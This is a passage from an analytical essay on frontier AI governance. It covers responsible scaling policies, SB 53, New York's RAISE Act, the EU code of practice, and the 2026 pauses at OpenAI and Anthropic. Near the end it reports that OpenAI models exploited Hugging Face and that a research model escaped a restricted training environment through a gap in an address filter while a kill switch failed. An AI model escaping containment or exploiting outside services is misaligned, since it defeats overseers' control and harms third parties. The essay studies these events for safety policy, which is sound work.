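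They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They were less concerned than others, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They would have liked it to make less demanding commitments unconditionally, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it released its most capable models. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the reports.

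Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had announced the change instead of quietly breaking its word later, but he thought it would make future agreements harder. If a company can withdraw a commitment when keeping it becomes a burden, he argued, its new commitments are statements of intent and should not be called commitments. He also saw a contradiction in Karnofsky's reasoning. Karnofsky had found that governments are much more willing to require what companies already do, which seems a reason for companies to commit to more.

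Karnofsky agreed with critics that the change would show regulators that companies didn't plan to take the most ambitious precautions alone, and that governments couldn't leave the matter to them. He believed both were true, so he saw little value in hiding them. This is a good argument for candour. It also means that the case for conditional commitments now depends on governments requiring the precautions that companies wouldn't take alone.

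### How much of the idea became law

Karnofsky hoped in 2023 that wide agreement on conditional pauses would lead to well-designed regulation. Three measures from that period require developers to write something like a responsible scaling policy and either publish it or submit it to regulators, but none specifies a capability that requires a particular safeguard or a halt.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains what thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and how they will reduce the risks, but they choose both the thresholds and the methods. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are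 in imminent danger, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements, with 72 hours to report an incident and larger fines for repeated violations. The bill the legislature first passed would also have forbidden a company to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's.

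The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding duties. Signatories must define levels of risk, partly by what a model can do, and decide which levels are acceptable. They may develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, they must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

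Karnofsky wrote that no regulation had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. One reader cited this part of the code as a counterexample, and was partly right, because the code does contain a conditional halt. But the company decides what is acceptable and assesses its own models, and regulators check its work. A company with optimistic leaders and one with pessimistic leaders could apply the same rule to the same model and reach opposite decisions. In Sunstein's terms, the code turned an incompletely specified agreement into a legal duty but left companies to specify most of it.

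SB 53 could in principle make a company's promise enforceable, since it requires the company to follow its framework. But it wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from changing its promise, because a company may revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The largest companies have also separated their legal documents from their voluntary ones. Anthropic meets its legal duties with its Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is separate from its Preparedness Framework, which can go beyond what the law requires and define catastrophic risk differently. So a promise to halt may well be in a voluntary document that the law doesn't cover.

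### Whether direct regulation would have done better

Habryka thought these results vindicated people who had argued in 2023 for slowing AI down directly. He estimated that roughly 60 percent of the field's talent and funding had gone into evaluations and policies built on them. The evaluations were supposed to show when a commitment applied, and the company policies were supposed to set out what would happen then. He had seen almost no progress towards putting such an if-then rule into American law, and thought nobody had worked out how a capability evaluation could trigger government action.

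Habryka saw more movement on measures that would affect developers immediately. SB 1047 would have made them liable for some harms, and Senator Bernie Sanders and other members of Congress had called for a moratorium on new data centres. He also counted the EU AI Act, because its duties apply to all developers of the most capable models, whether or not any of those models has proved dangerous. He thought some of the arguments against data centres were confused, particularly on the environment, but that the public's general unease about AI was roughly right.

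Karnofsky drew nearly the opposite lesson. Political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of what he had hoped, and he thought this was worse news for advocates of an immediate pause than for advocates of a conditional one. He had seen almost no support for limiting the size of training runs. Governments had used computing power only to decide who must file reports. Meanwhile, testing for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards to match had changed how companies behaved, and SB 53 and the EU code had adopted parts of this approach.

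Habryka replied that he was comparing conditional commitments with the whole range of taxes, liability rules, audits and restrictions that could slow development gradually, not with a sudden pause in 2023, which he had never thought feasible. Karnofsky objected that this compared a broad approach with a narrow one. He suggested comparing explicit attempts to slow AI with attempts to pass laws based on RSPs, or direct regulation in general with testing and transparency in general. He thought the conditional approach was ahead in both comparisons.

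The laws actually passed support Karnofsky more than Habryka. SB 1047 failed, and the moratorium was only a proposal. The EU measures contain some of what each man wanted, so they don't help either of them much. But the parts of the conditional approach that succeeded were the tests and the paperwork, which pessimists had accepted mainly because a halt was supposed to follow. Habryka's complaint about wasted effort is harder to judge, since nobody knows what the same people would have achieved by lobbying for direct limits. He did withdraw an exaggerated suggestion that most of Anthropic's safety work had revolved around its RSP, and reduced his estimate to 15 or 20 percent.

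Another participant, who had favoured RSPs, wrote that Habryka's view of the policies had aged better than their own. The exchange took place in early 2026. By the end of the summer, the US government had taken two leading models off the market, and OpenAI had interrupted its training.

### What stopped AI developers in 2026

The government acted first. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at that scale, so it had to withdraw the models everywhere. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts that less than two weeks earlier, the White House had issued an executive order that explicitly barred mandatory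 licensing.

Fear of what the models could do was part of the background. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces the government's process to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had formidable hacking abilities. But officials had not published what level of ability would lead to such an order or what safeguards would lift it. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article in which the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government had enormous power over these models and no coherent standard for using it.

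Even the immediate cause of the order is disputed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* gives two explanations. Some people think Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. Others see the order as the next step in a quarrel that began when Anthropic tried to restrict how the Pentagon used its models. The legal analysts at Just Security couldn't tell why the government had singled out Anthropic.

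Officials therefore issued the order at their own discretion, and capability was likely one of several reasons. Few people on either side of the older argument liked it. The Center for American Progress called the result de facto licensing. The R Street Institute, a market-minded organisation that had opposed SB 1047, argued in *The Fable Fiasco* that it amounted to the preclearance regime the executive order had disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary system.

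#### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI's first pause was much closer to what the designers of conditional commitments intended. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defined a "critical" level of hacking ability, which a model would reach if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If a model reached that level, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards and security standards.

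On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from its tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the next day that the company was pausing all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Like Anthropic in its ASL-3 decision, OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

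Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI said it slowed down because Astra might have crossed the threshold and because, in a separate incident, other OpenAI models had exploited Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Immediately after that incident, it had already stopped some research in which models could run code or reach the internet.

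A capability trigger that OpenAI had published 16 months earlier led to the restrictions of 7 August. The two-week pause had mixed causes, and OpenAI itself decided how long it would last and which work it would cover.

It is less clear whether OpenAI did everything it had promised. Some training of Astra continued under the stricter controls, although the framework called for a halt until the company had specified the safeguards. OpenAI could therefore end the halt by writing them down. It had also expected to update the framework before any model became critical, but in mid-August, when a model had possibly reached that level, it was still planning the update.

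OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model met the critical threshold. Two days later, OpenAI released it with stronger protections, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes. Less than four weeks had passed since the company first said it couldn't rule out the danger. An optimist who accepted a conditional rule would have hoped for about this, a short delay followed by a useful product. A pessimist would notice that OpenAI set the standard for its most dangerous category when the model was already on its servers, and then judged for itself that it had met the standard.

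Yudkowsky had said in the spring that, as far as he could recall, AI companies always broke promises to do something safe and expensive when the time came to keep them. He allowed one exception, from the early history of DeepMind. OpenAI's response is at least a partial second exception. The company reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as what it monitored. That was a small burden compared with the years-long pause that Anthropic had feared, so it is weak evidence of whether a company would keep a promise of that size.

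#### The pause nobody had planned for

OpenAI's second pause began after an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September. The model got out through a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had also failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

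The company began this pause because a safeguard it was relying on had failed, not because a model had reached a capability threshold. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company now trains these models without live internet access and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

While the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not the model had crossed a threshold. This requirement resembles the reversed burden of proof that critics of Anthropic's first policy had wanted. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, so for now the proposal is more a goal than a rule.

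No trigger led to Anthropic's delay in November and, according to Amodei, no incident did either. In April, Mowshowitz had said that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, he would publicly admit he had been wrong about the company. A delay of six weeks or more to the start of one model's training may not be what he had in mind, and the rise in Anthropic's share price that morning suggests investors didn't consider it very costly.
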